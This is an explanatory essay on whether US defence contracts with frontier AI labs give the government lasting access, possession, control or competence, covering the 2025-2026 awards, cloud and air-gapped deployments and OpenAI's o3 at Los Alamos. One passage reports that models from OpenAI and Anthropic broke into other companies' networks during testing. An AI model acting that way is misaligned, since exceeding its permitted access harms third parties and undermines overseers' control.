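# Do national security contracts with frontier AI labs transfer capability to governments?

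## What it would mean for capability to transfer

Since 2025 the United States government has bought advanced artificial intelligence from a small number of private firms, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, for its armed forces, intelligence agencies and civilian offices. Such a purchase can provide temporary use, like buying a year of electricity, or a lasting ability to operate without the seller, like buying a power station and training government engineers to run it. Where the AI contracts fall between these two depends partly on their terms and partly on how the technology works.

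### Frontier models and the firms that train them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and the firms that train such models are called frontier labs. A general-purpose model can summarise a report, translate a letter and write computer code, whereas older systems did one job each. A model is a very large network of simple processing units. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that a model's weights are the strengths of the connections between those units. The weights are numbers that hold what the model has learned. Anyone with a usable copy of them and enough computers can run the model.

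Training produces a model's weights. Developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly whenever the network makes a mistake. This first stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A second, smaller stage shapes how the model answers and which requests it refuses. Developers can later retrain the model on new data, or fine-tune it, which is a lighter form of retraining, to suit it to material such as medical images or military documents.

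Running a model differs from training one because the weights stay fixed while the model answers questions. A customer can use a model for years without learning anything about how it was made. Because use doesn't change the weights, a tendency to refuse that was learned in training remains until someone trains it out.

Private firms train nearly all notable AI models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counted 95 such models for 2025, of which industry made 87 and universities, working alone, made one. Cost, the usual explanation, cannot fully account for this. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025) set ceilings totaling $800 million on its four AI awards in 2025, a sum of the same order.

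Ownership of computers is a better explanation. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), governments and universities owned about 60% of the world's AI supercomputing power in 2019 and about 15% in 2025, while companies' share rose from under 40% to about 80%. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of all AI computing power at the end of 2025. Still, a government could rent machines from these companies, as some AI developers do.

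Know-how is harder to obtain by contract. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a blogger who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier lab, writes that the labs have no settled recipe for success and that the knowledge of a handful of researchers separates the leaders from the middle of the pack. Meta hired such researchers from its rivals, with pay packages in the tens of millions of dollars, but had not regained its place among the top American labs when the essay appeared. A state laboratory would also lack the labs' millions of paying users, whose fees and feedback go into the next model. This is one insider's view, but it fits Meta's case better than the idea that money alone determines success.

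### The deals of 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, versions of its Claude models for national security agencies. According to a source in Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025), they can run in top secret settings. On 14 July the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In August the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole federal government, announced offers of ChatGPT for a dollar per agency (GSA, 6 August 2025) and Claude for a dollar (GSA, 12 August 2025). On 27 February 2026 OpenAI agreed to terms for the Pentagon's classified work, while the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic over limits on military use were collapsing. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements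 with eight companies, not including Anthropic, to put their AI on its classified networks.

*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the prototypes the firms agreed to build in July 2025 became the basis of the tools now on the classified networks. It draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents, many heavily redacted, that The Intercept obtained by suing the government.

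### Four things that "capability" can mean

*Access* is being able to run a model on terms its owner sets. It may come through a chat window or an API, which lets the customer's own software send requests to the model. Some firms also let customers fine-tune a model without giving them the weights. Access lasts only as long as the agreement. OpenAI's dollar offer was for one year (OpenAI, *Providing ChatGPT to the entire U.S. federal workforce*, 2025), and the successor deal that GSA announced in September 2026 runs for 27 months and is priced by use.

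*Possession* means holding a usable copy of a model's weights on machines one controls. Judging by OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the February 2026 deal gives the Pentagon access without possession. OpenAI supplies the model only through the cloud, runs the safety software around it, and can end the contract if the Pentagon breaks the terms.

*Control* is the power to decide which uses a model may serve and how it behaves, and to change or stop it. A government can have access to a model without controlling it. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reports that the military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates". A customer that controlled the model would not have needed to ask. Claude Gov refuses less when it handles classified material because Anthropic built it that way after hearing from its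 government customers.

Having a copy of a model does not guarantee control over it. An agency can download the weights of Meta's Llama models today, but the licence restricts how it may use them, and the models still refuse requests that Meta trained them to refuse. A state can also have some control without a copy if the law lets it dictate terms to the firm that has one.

*Competence* is having the people, data, computers and institutions to evaluate, adapt or build models without the supplier. A government can have access, possession or control without it. An office that drafts letters with ChatGPT has access, but learns only how to use ChatGPT for that task. An agency may possess a model but have no staff who can tell when its answers are wrong once the contractor that installed it has left. An official with the legal power to order a supplier to remove a model's refusals might have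 to take the supplier's word that the new version works as well as the old one. Conversely, a government institute full of former lab researchers could know how to retrain a frontier model but have none to work on.

Capability transfers, as the term is used here, when the state makes a lasting gain in possession, control or competence. Access that ends with the contract does not count by itself, although it may lead to competence if people learn enough from it. This definition may seem too strict, because temporary access can be valuable. An army that can use a good model during the one war it fights has got what it needed, even if it loses access afterwards. But the value of that access doesn't settle what the army would have left if the supplier withdrew during the war.

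### If the firm stopped cooperating

That last case supplies a test, which is to ask what the government could still do tomorrow, in six months and in two years if the firm stopped cooperating today. The test matters even if the firm isn't hostile, because it might go bankrupt or fall behind. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, made this argument in September 2026. He said that relying on a single model was a mistake regardless of the quarrel with Anthropic, because that model might have fallen behind.

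Analysts at two imaginary agencies use the same frontier model to summarise intelligence reports. One agency rents access to the model, which runs on the vendor's machines. The other has a copy of the weights on its own computers, in a building with no internet connection.

If the firm cuts off access, an agency that rents the model can no longer use it. The agency keeps its documents, its notes on which instructions worked, any test questions its staff wrote, and the habits they formed. An agency that holds the weights can keep using the model, provided that it has engineers who can keep the system running. The firm may have a legal claim to the return of its weights, but it cannot shut the model off. NTIA, a US government agency that studied models with public weights, similarly noted that the developer cannot rescind access once the weights are out.

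Six months on, the position of an agency that rents its models depends on what else the market offers. The Pentagon's break with Anthropic gives some idea of how quickly an agency can switch. On 10 September 2026, more than six months after the talks failed, Michael said about 90% of the classified work had already moved to other suppliers. That is quick for a large bureaucracy, but the Pentagon's situation was easier than the one in the test. Rival labs were eager to step in, and the remaining work was evidently still running on Claude, so the Pentagon was never left without a model. If no rival had been willing to sell, it could have fallen back on open-weight models, which anyone can download. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report* put the best of these less than a year behind the best closed models.

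The agency holding the copy has the same model it had on the first day, without fixes or newer versions. A copy obtained by compulsion is what jhallard calls "a depreciating asset" and stops being frontier within a quarter. The harm depends on the task. The model will summarize reports as well as it did before, but a six-month lag could matter a great deal in cyber operations against an opponent with newer models.

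By the two-year mark, the holding agency has lost most of its advantage. If downloadable models trail the best closed ones by less than a year, a model that led the field on the day of the break will have a free equal within about a year and a free superior soon after. The agency would then be better off downloading a newer model, which the renting agency can do too. On present figures, holding a copy gives a government an advantage for about a year. That advantage could last longer if the developers who now publish their weights stopped doing so and the lag grew.

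After two years, the remaining difference between the agencies would be their staff's competence. Staff who had spent that time testing and retraining a model on their own machines could adapt each new open-weight release to their work, and a few might be able to help build a model. Holding the weights gives engineers a model to practise on, but the agency still has to hire them. An agency that rented a model and had hired good engineers would be better placed than one that held the weights and had not.

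### Three positions

People who have studied the contracts disagree about what governments gain from them. Some think the contracts build state capability, because officials and soldiers who work with frontier models acquire skills that remain after a contract ends. Others think the contracts leave the state dependent on the same few firms for every new model. Still others think the contract terms matter less than the state's legal power over firms, since a government that can compel or punish a supplier has less need to own what the supplier has.

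The Pentagon's CDAO justified the 2025 awards partly by saying it expected them to broaden the department's experience with frontier AI. In DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026), Lauren Kahn, an analyst at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington, argued that the 2026 agreements could also bring learning, because users who can compare several models come to see how differently they behave. This is plausible, but it describes skill in using models, which is the easiest part of competence to acquire and the furthest from building them.

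Michael, at the Pentagon, shares the worry about dependence and has called reliance on any one partner irresponsible. The department has responded by signing more suppliers, which protects it against the loss of one firm but leaves it dependent on the industry as a whole.

Those who put legal power first would reject the premise of the test, because they doubt that a firm could simply stop cooperating. They can point to the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, which excludes a supplier's product from government systems. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that a federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026, with one judge dissenting. But the power to exclude a firm does not help a government that wants its model. To get the model, the Pentagon had threatened to use the Defense Production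 Act, a Korean War-era statute that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, found the government's case under the statute strong for getting an existing product ahead of other customers, arguable for getting it without the firm's restrictions on use, and doubtful for making the firm retrain the model.

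## What the 2025 Pentagon contracts oblige each side to provide

In 2025 the Pentagon obtained frontier models by agreement, without using the Defense Production Act. OpenAI received the first award in June, and Anthropic, Google and xAI received theirs in July. Each award is a two-year agreement to build prototypes, worth up to $200 million.

The public notices described the work in a sentence. OpenAI was to develop "prototype frontier AI capabilities" for "warfighting and enterprise domains", where enterprise means office work such as procurement, personnel and health records. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon tapping OpenAI, other vendors for ‘frontier AI’ projects*, a CDAO official added that the firm would prototype "agentic workflows", in which software carries out a chain of steps with little prompting from a person. The two sides agreed to work together before settling on a product. An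 OpenAI spokesperson said the applications were "yet to be determined", and according to NBC News' *Musk's xAI was a late addition*, the Pentagon expected each firm to spend several weeks talking to military offices and working out what to build.

### How a prototype agreement works

All four awards are other transaction agreements, which fall outside the government's standard procurement rules. GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, describes the two sides as starting from a "blank sheet of paper". With no standard clauses, the government gets what its negotiators wrote into each agreement. These agreements appeal to firms that dislike the usual intellectual property terms or don't want to set up a special accounting system for one customer. But the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) points out that the exemption also removes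 rules meant to promote transparency, accountability and competition.

The governing statute, the U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*, defines a prototype broadly enough to include a trial of a commercial product for a military purpose. Using an existing chatbot on a supply problem could qualify. If an agreement is expected to cost between $100 million and $500 million, the head of the contracting office must find in writing that this type of agreement is essential to the project's success. Above $500 million, the Pentagon must also notify the defence committees in Congress 30 days ahead. Each of the four $200 million awards is below that threshold, but a single $800 million award would have exceeded it.

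If the Pentagon chose a firm competitively and the firm completes its prototype successfully, the department may give it a production contract without inviting other bids. OpenAI told DefenseScoop that its project was structured with such a follow-on in mind. Producing a radar or a vehicle means making many copies of the prototype, but for a model that the supplier runs, production would more likely mean wider access for longer. Pentagon staff might learn enough during the prototype stage to judge rival bids well, but the department can skip the bidding in which they would use that knowledge.

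Past agreements are a poor guide to how often prototypes reach production. The Pentagon committed more than $16 billion to prototype agreements in the 2024 fiscal year, but GAO found that the department did not know how many had resulted in production because it does not track the standard contracts that follow them.

### The money behind the ceiling

The Pentagon has legally committed, or "obligated", far less than each agreement's ceiling, which is the most it may spend. The notice for Google's award, which appears in EnvZone's *Google Public Sector Lands $200M DOD Contract to Develop Frontier AI* (2025), gives a value of $200 million and an initial obligation of $1,999,998. HigherGov's procurement records list the same initial obligation for OpenAI (*HQ08832590012*), Anthropic (*HQ08832590014*) and a company called AIQ Phase LLC (*HQ08832590015*). The last is presumably xAI's award, since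 the Pentagon announced four awards and the other three have their own records. The four initial obligations total about $8 million, or 1% of the combined $800 million ceiling.

Only OpenAI's record is recent enough to show later changes to the contract. By 31 March 2026, a month after OpenAI's deal for classified work, the Pentagon had moved the end date from June 2026 to June 2027 and raised the amount obligated by one dollar. The record may lag behind events, and it would not show money that reached OpenAI through other contracts or secret budgets.

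At least one other contract exists. Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* describes a $3.5 million agreement for OpenAI to train staff at Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare branch, to use its platform. Based on public figures, this contract brought OpenAI more money than the award that made headlines.

Spending can also fall far below the ceiling in defense agreements outside AI. The Army gave Microsoft a ten-year production agreement worth up to $21.9 billion for augmented-reality headsets, but the headsets ran into technical trouble and the Army later scaled the agreement back. According to GAO, the Pentagon committed $1.7 billion to Microsoft through other transaction agreements of all kinds from fiscal year 2021 through 2024. The ceilings on the AI awards still have value for the firms, because the CDAO can spend up to them by using options it already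 holds. Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* noted at the time that the CDAO has no obligation to do so.

### What each side hands over

Citing contract documents that The Intercept obtained, Biddle reports that each firm agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics and intelligence to combat, and to give the Pentagon access to its best language models. All four agreements also contain an information-sharing provision, under which the firms brief officials on how frontier models perform, what people use them for, and where the technology is heading, and comment on the Pentagon's plans for adopting AI.

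The firms also give presentations at technical meetings, and their engineers and policy experts join the Pentagon in tabletop exercises, where participants talk through a simulated situation. They forecast the risks their coming models may bring. Google's other tasks include seminars on responsible use and briefings on how adversaries of the United States use AI.

In return, the firms may receive benchmark datasets (sets of test tasks, here drawn from military work), briefings on missions and threats, and the Pentagon's plans for future use of AI. Under the published wording, the firms have pledged to give their own briefings but are only approved to receive the Pentagon's material, which "could include" these items. So apart from payment, the Pentagon seems to owe the firms little that they could insist on.

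The table sorts these items by the kind of capability each gives the state.

| What passes | From whom | Kind of capability for the state | What remains if the firm leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the firm's best models | Firm | Access | Nothing that runs |
| Prototypes of military tools | Firm | Access; perhaps possession of the surrounding software | Software that needs another model to work |
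| Briefings on present and coming models | Firm | Competence in choosing what to buy | Knowledge that dates quickly |
| Seminars and technical meetings | Firm | Competence in using models | Trained staff, until they change posts |
| Tabletop exercises | Both | Competence in planning | Experience and written lessons |
| Risk forecasts | Firm | Competence in evaluation, if staff can check them | The forecasts themselves |
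| Engineers placed with military units (OpenAI, from February 2026) | Firm | Access; competence if they teach as they work | Whatever military staff picked up |
| Test data, mission briefings and AI plans | Pentagon | None directly; better models later | The Pentagon's own copy |

None of these items gives the Pentagon possession or control of a frontier model. An Anthropic official said in DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* that the company does not share its weights. The other three firms did not answer the outlet's questions. It is less clear whether the prototypes transfer capability. A firm might build a tool that connects its model to military databases, and the Pentagon might keep that tool, depending on the intellectual property terms. Without the firm's model, the tool would need another model and someone able to connect it.

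Competence has the most entries, but they cover a narrow range. A seminar can teach an analyst to write better instructions, and a briefing can help an official decide whether to buy now or wait for the next version. The published passages do not oblige any firm to teach government engineers how to train a model, or to hand over the data and code it used to train its own.

### Which way the knowledge flows

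The CDAO presented the exchange as two-way. The second of the two aims in its July 2025 announcement was to improve the firms' understanding of national security needs. All four agreements refer to "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for fields such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. In such a cycle, the military tries a model and reports where it fails, and the firm improves it. Both sides learn from this, though the firm owns the improved model.

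The Pentagon still has its test data after sharing them with a lab, but the two sides can do different things with what they learn from each other. A lab that learns where its model misreads intelligence reports can train the next version to do better, which builds that knowledge into the product. An official who learns that a better version is six months away can postpone a purchase, but this knowledge stops being useful once the new version arrives.

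Sharing test data can also make the tests less useful. Once a lab has trained a model on a test, or on similar tasks, a high score is weak evidence of how the model will handle unfamiliar work, so a buyer that wants to compare suppliers fairly has to withhold some tests. If the CDAO writes its own tests and keeps some in reserve, the awards could give it a lasting ability to evaluate models, because it could use the same methods on any later model from any supplier. If it shares all its test data with the firms and relies on the scores they report, it will have helped improve their products but learned less about how to evaluate them.

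A related difficulty is that Google agreed to "inform" the Pentagon's strategy on frontier AI while also having frontier AI to sell. The Pentagon has good reason to seek such advice, because officials cannot plan sensibly around models they have never seen, and few outsiders know what the labs will release next. The Washington Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI offers government customers a look at its future plans. OpenAI has since said that the Pentagon will convene a working group of leaders from the labs, the cloud companies and the Pentagon's own policy and operational staff. Advice from several rivals is safer than advice from one, since each has reason to point out the others' weaknesses, but none has much reason to say that an older or cheaper model would be enough, or that no model is needed.

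Sophia Goodfriend, a research fellow at the University of Cambridge who studies machine learning in military conflict, told Biddle that the documents show labs and their staff far more closely integrated into military AI development than people had understood. OpenAI's amendment of 27 February 2026 supports that description. It provides for company engineers to work inside the military, helping government employees install and use its system. They can go to "warfighting support settings", which include the combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American forces in a region or a field such as cyber operations.

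Close integration of this sort can build the government's own skill or substitute for it. A military programmer becomes more capable if an engineer spends six months working alongside them, explaining why a tool fails and letting them fix it. If the engineer does the repairs alone because the command is busy, the command gets a working tool but will need another engineer when it breaks. Wartime pressure favours the second pattern. Under the published text, the engineers will "aid" government employees, which could mean either, and no disclosed term requires that a government employee be able to take over the work.

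The engineers will also learn things that few people outside the armed forces know, such as which tasks commanders trust to a model and how its errors show up in practice. They will keep that knowledge after the work ends, which gives OpenAI an advantage over rival firms that lack it and later bid for the same work, even if the Pentagon owns every document that OpenAI's engineers wrote.

### Who forecasts the risks

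Under the agreements, the firms take part in "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which they predict dangers that their own future models might create. According to the contracts, the labs have experience in such forecasting and a clear view of the next wave of the technology, so they can help the Pentagon better understand the risks from upcoming models and avoid "strategic surprise".

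Heidy Khlaaf, who was a safety engineer at OpenAI and is chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, objects that a firm asked to report the risks of its own products has a conflict of interest. She told Biddle that the labs' forecasts so far have offered little evidence and focused on dangers that suit the firms, such as an AI arms race or speculative threats to human existence. A forecast of an arms race is also an argument for buying more AI. She wants independent assessment instead, and thinks it is undemocratic for labs to become the judges of risk when lives are at stake.

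Khlaaf also pointed to disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that their models had broken into other companies' networks during testing, and questioned whether such firms are fit to help design safeguards. The episodes show that the labs cannot fully control what they build. They are weaker evidence that the labs can't be relied on to warn of dangers, because the public learned of them from the labs.

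The reasoning behind the contracts is sound but incomplete. A lab's staff usually know more than outsiders do about the models it is still building, so the Pentagon would be worse informed if it refused to hear from them. Khlaaf's objection concerns the next step, when someone in government has to decide whether to believe the briefing. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told DefenseScoop in 2025 that confidence in a model requires both the companies' own test results and the government's ability to run tests itself. The CDAO told the same outlet that it would assess the models' opportunities and risks during the prototype work, but gave no details. Khlaaf noted that the Pentagon had recently halved its office for operational testing, which checks whether weapons and other systems work under realistic conditions.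 A firm's forecast makes the government more competent when government testers can use it to decide what to examine, but without such testers the Pentagon has to rely on the firm's own claims.

### What the redactions conceal

As the prototype work went on, new versions of the contracts added deliverables for the firms. The government blacked out the descriptions of these additions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. The published pages therefore don't show whether the additions are only more of the same, such as further tools and briefings, or also include something the state would keep, such as a model adapted on government machines or a set of tests that the Pentagon owns.

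OpenAI's February amendment has a section on testing, evaluating and refining the firm's "mission models", but Biddle found all the text under that heading blacked out, as is a section on system oversight. The hidden text could help show whether the contract transfers capability. Government staff would gain skills that are hard to learn in seminars if they did the testing and helped with the refining, whereas if OpenAI does both, the Pentagon is getting access to a better-suited product. An earlier version defined mission models as having "minimal refusal rates", but OpenAI and the Pentagon both say the final contract has no such wording.

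That dispute also affects how far the rest of the collection can be trusted. The Intercept had asked for signed contracts only, and none of the pages it received is marked as a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that the disputed version was the executed contract, then withdrew the confirmation within hours and later called it "not the final version". If a draft was released by mistake, other documents in the collection may be drafts too. Terms that appear in all four agreements are less likely to be the result of such an error than a clause found in a single version. The documents on classified work released by September 2026 covered OpenAI's deal but not the equivalent agreements with Google and xAI.

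Members of Congress have also complained about this lack of information. In a July 2026 letter to the defence secretary, Senator Elizabeth Warren said the Pentagon had given Congress no details of the eight classified-network agreements except that they allow all lawful operational use (Warren 2026). She asked for the full text and for any differences between the companies' terms. GAO may also be able to examine the companies' records. The statute generally requires a prototype agreement that provides for more than $5 million in payments to give GAO's auditors this access, although officials can waive the requirement and firms new to government audits have partial protection.

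### How much the money counts

An award spent to its ceiling would bring a firm $100 million a year. OpenAI's revenue was running at $10 billion a year when it won its award in June 2025, according to Breaking Defense, so $100 million would have been 1% of its revenue. Because the ceiling is fixed, that share shrinks as a firm grows. For a firm taking in $40 billion a year, it would be 0.25%.

The Pentagon obligated $2 million under OpenAI's award, which equals less than two hours of the company's sales at its June 2025 pace of about $1.1 million an hour. That is also a small fraction of the pay packages that Meta offered individual researchers. A budget of that size can buy some engineers' time and a series of briefings, but not the knowledge that gives a lab its lead.

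The Pentagon therefore has little financial leverage over these firms as a buyer. It cannot expect a lab to accept unwelcome terms for fear of losing $100 million a year, and the break with Anthropic supports this. Fortune (2026) judged that losing the contract was not a huge blow to a company on track for at least $18 billion in revenue that year. Poulson cites a Financial Times report in which an investor put Anthropic's yearly revenue at $19 billion in early March, days after the break, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025.

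Revenue shares understate what the firms stand to gain. A successful prototype can lead to a production contract without competition, and the Pentagon's budget is about a trillion dollars a year. An award also serves as a reference for other customers. OpenAI and xAI both announced new government sales units along with their awards. These prospects may explain why firms whose time is so expensive agreed to do so much for an initial $2 million. They also give the Pentagon some influence while a firm is still hoping for the larger contract. To use it, the department would have to ask for lasting benefits, such as training for its engineers or rights in the adapted models, before awarding the production contract, because the firm has less reason to agree afterwards.

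## Where government models run and who holds the weights

Rights in an adapted model are of little use to an agency that can reach the model only through its supplier's machines. Running a model means loading its weights into the memory of suitable chips, along with a program that uses them to compute answers to users' questions. The user sees only the answers, while the machine's administrator can usually copy the model's files. Anyone who can replace those files decides which version the user gets. How much capability a government would keep after a break with a supplier therefore depends heavily on where the model runs and who administers it.

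The table lists six arrangements, starting with the one in which a government holds least.

| Arrangement | Who owns the machines | Who can read or copy the weights | Who installs updates | What still works if the firm withdraws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor's ordinary service | The vendor or its cloud company | The vendor | The vendor, whenever it likes | Nothing |
| A separate government cloud (ChatGPT Gov, ChatGPT Mil, Grok for Government) | A cloud company | The vendor, perhaps the cloud company | The vendor or cloud company, under government security rules | Nothing, once the service closes |
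| A classified cloud run by a contractor (Claude Gov on Amazon) | The cloud company | Perhaps the cloud company, but not the agency | The cloud company, with government approval | The installed model, while the cloud company keeps it running |
| An air-gapped installation on government premises (Gemini) | Usually the agency | Possibly only the vendor, if it encrypts them | Whoever operates the site, from files the vendor supplies | The installed model, until the hardware fails or a licence runs out |
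| Weights on a government-owned computer (OpenAI's o3 at Los Alamos) | The government | Undisclosed | Undisclosed, but OpenAI has to supply any new version | The installed model |
| Openly published weights | The agency, or anyone it rents from | Everyone | The agency | Everything |

### Commercial services and government clouds

An official who opens ChatGPT in a web browser uses the same service as the general public. The vendor can change the model at any time without asking. The official gets each new model on launch day but keeps only saved documents when the account closes.

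A government cloud is a separate group of machines that a cloud company runs under the government's security rules. The Pentagon grades these clouds by Impact Level. Level 5 is the highest for unclassified data, and Level 6 covers data classified Secret. In January 2025, OpenAI announced ChatGPT Gov, a version of ChatGPT that agencies could set up in their own accounts on Microsoft's Azure cloud, including the part reserved for government. An agency that did so managed its own users and security settings, but the model ran on Microsoft's machines and the agency did not receive the weights.

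ChatGPT Mil, the later version for the military, and xAI's Grok for Government, sold under the Starshield name, run on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reports that both joined Google's Gemini there on 31 August 2026, having cleared Impact Level 5. That clearance concerns the data that staff type in and gives the Pentagon no control over the models themselves. Part of its purpose, according to TechRadar's *Pentagon launches ChatGPT and Grok models for 'warfighter needs'*, is to keep those data away from the systems that handle consumer traffic.

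### Two kinds of classified cloud

On classified networks, users reach the developer's model through more companies. Anthropic's *Responsible AI that meets government needs* lists Claude Gov on Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running several developers' models on its own machines. Anthropic announced in 2025 that Palantir, a software company that sells to armies and intelligence agencies, had built Claude into its tools for classified work. The military uses Claude mainly through one of those tools, the Maven Smart System, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic*. An analyst who asks Claude a question may depend on Palantir for the software, Amazon for the machine and Anthropic for the model.

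Anthropic's staff cannot log into a Pentagon system to alter or disable Claude, or see what military users type, according to a court filing by Thiyagu Ramasamy, the company's head of public sector, quoted in *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026). He wrote that the company can update the model only if the government and the cloud provider both approve. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, since the Pentagon was accusing it of being able to sabotage operations, but the government later backed away from that accusation in court. Anthropic has also told a court that the Pentagon can test models before deploying them, as Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports.

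The Pentagon can therefore veto changes to Claude. If a new version refuses too many requests, officials can keep the old one. They cannot improve the model themselves, because Anthropic does not share the weights.

If Anthropic withdrew, it could not shut Claude down itself, and the model would keep running until Amazon removed it. Consistent with this, some of the Pentagon's classified work was evidently still running on Claude in September, months after the break of February 2026. In the spring, the Pentagon told a court that it was working with cloud companies to ensure that Anthropic's leaders could not change the installed systems unilaterally. The Pentagon therefore depended more on Amazon than on Anthropic for day-to-day operation. Whether Amazon would keep a model running against its developer's wishes is untested, because Anthropic wanted to keep the customer and was still proposing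 contract terms on 4 March.

OpenAI's cloud deal of February 2026 keeps the vendor much more involved. OpenAI runs safety software around the model, its "safety stack", which includes smaller programs called classifiers that check requests and answers for forbidden uses. The company updates the classifiers itself and expects them to show whether the Pentagon is keeping to the agreed limits. By changing a classifier, OpenAI could change what users get without changing the model's weights. Its public statement does not specify whether the Pentagon has to approve each change, or how much classified traffic OpenAI's cleared staff can see.

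If OpenAI withdrew, the people who run the safety stack would leave too. The Pentagon would probably lose more in the first week than it would have if Anthropic had stopped supporting Claude, even though both models run in classified clouds.

OpenAI also refuses to put its models on "edge devices", meaning computers in the field, such as those aboard drones. It argues that keeping its models in the cloud rules out their use in fully autonomous weapons, which would need a model on board. For OpenAI, the restriction has the advantage of not relying on anyone to watch what the customer does. But a customer with its own usable copy could put the model on any hardware able to run it.

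### Gemini without a connection

Google sells Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud, which SiliconANGLE's *Google looks to spearhead AI adoption in the public sector* (2024) describes as Google's cloud software running on servers in the customer's data centre. Google Cloud describes an air-gapped version as authorised for the US government's Secret and Top Secret missions, and later announced Impact Level 6 authorisation for the system and for an air-gapped appliance. Buyers outside the United States want the same isolation, and SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers* names three Singapore government bodies among the early adopters.

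Without a network connection, Google can't monitor, change or switch off the model remotely. Someone has to bring each update in and install it on site. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* advertises the product as "fully managed", so the customer is paying for maintenance as well as software. If the maintenance staff work for Google or a contractor, the agency could lose them in a dispute, though the model would keep running.

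An agency can run Gemini on its own premises without holding a usable copy of the model. The software has to let staff send requests and receive answers, but it need not give them access to the weights. An Nvidia executive quoted in Google's announcement praises the product's use of confidential computing, which isolates data inside the hardware while the chips process it, so that even the machine's administrator cannot read it. Customers like this because it protects their documents, but a vendor can use the same technique to hide its weights from them. The agency could then own the server and control physical access to it, yet be unable to move the model to another machine.

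### OpenAI's o3 at Los Alamos

The hardest arrangement to classify is at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, which designs nuclear weapons. The Department of Energy oversees it, and a contractor, Triad National Security, manages it. In January 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that it would install OpenAI's o-series models, which reason through a problem before answering, on its own supercomputer, Venado. The weights arrived that May. According to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, an OpenAI representative, under armed guard, brought the weights of a model called o3 to the laboratory in locked metal briefcases.

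Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reported that Venado had moved to a classified network by August. Los Alamos shares it there with scientists from the other two nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, who use it to study such matters as how plutonium ages. The move cut off unclassified research projects that had been using the machine. It also put o3 on a government computer with no link to the internet, so OpenAI cannot shut the model off remotely, and o3 could keep running if the partnership ended.

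That protection has some value to the laboratory. Gary Grider, its director for high-performance computing, told Vox he was surprised by how fast people "became dependent on it".

Whether Los Alamos fully possesses o3 depends on what its staff can do with the model's files. In their announcements, the laboratory and OpenAI explain where the model runs and who uses it, and Vox reports how it got there. None of the three mentions a right to copy or inspect the weights or to retrain the model. Whether Los Alamos has those rights is not publicly settled, though the known facts make some answers more likely than others.

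Copying the weights is the easiest of these. A supercomputer's administrators can normally read any file on it, so they could copy the weights unless OpenAI encrypted them and kept the key. An agreement could also forbid copying even if it remained technically possible. Some restriction seems likely, because OpenAI sent the model under armed guard and presumably considered what would happen to the files after delivery.

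Moving o3 to newer hardware may show how much Los Alamos can do without OpenAI. Supercomputers at the laboratory now last about three to five years, according to Vox, and Venado, which runs o3, dates from 2024. The Department of Energy's *NNSA, LANL Codesign Next-Gen Supercomputers with Tech Partners* (2026) sets out plans for two new machines there, Mission and Vision, which Hewlett Packard Enterprise will build with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. If the laboratory's staff can transfer o3 to one of these machines without OpenAI's help, they hold a usable copy, but if OpenAI has to deliver the weights again, the laboratory is only hosting the model.

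Los Alamos can test o3 by asking it questions. It had already helped assess the reasoning of an earlier OpenAI model, o1, and had studied with the company whether advanced models could help someone make biological weapons. None of this work requires seeing the weights. Researchers would need to see them to study the model's internal workings, for instance by recording which parts of the network become active when it handles a question about explosives. That could help explain why the model makes a particular mistake, which matters in weapons work, but no published account describes such research on o3.

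Retraining would bring the largest gain. The United States conducted more than 1,000 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992, and OpenAI could not by itself build a model trained on the records. Venado has 2,560 of Nvidia's Grace Hopper chips, far fewer than the tens of thousands that a frontier lab uses for a first training run, but probably enough for fine-tuning. The staff would also need training software, which involves much more than the program that runs a finished model. Vox writes that the test records are now training data for AI, but this doesn't show that anyone has retrained o3 on them, because the laboratory has long done its own machine learning.

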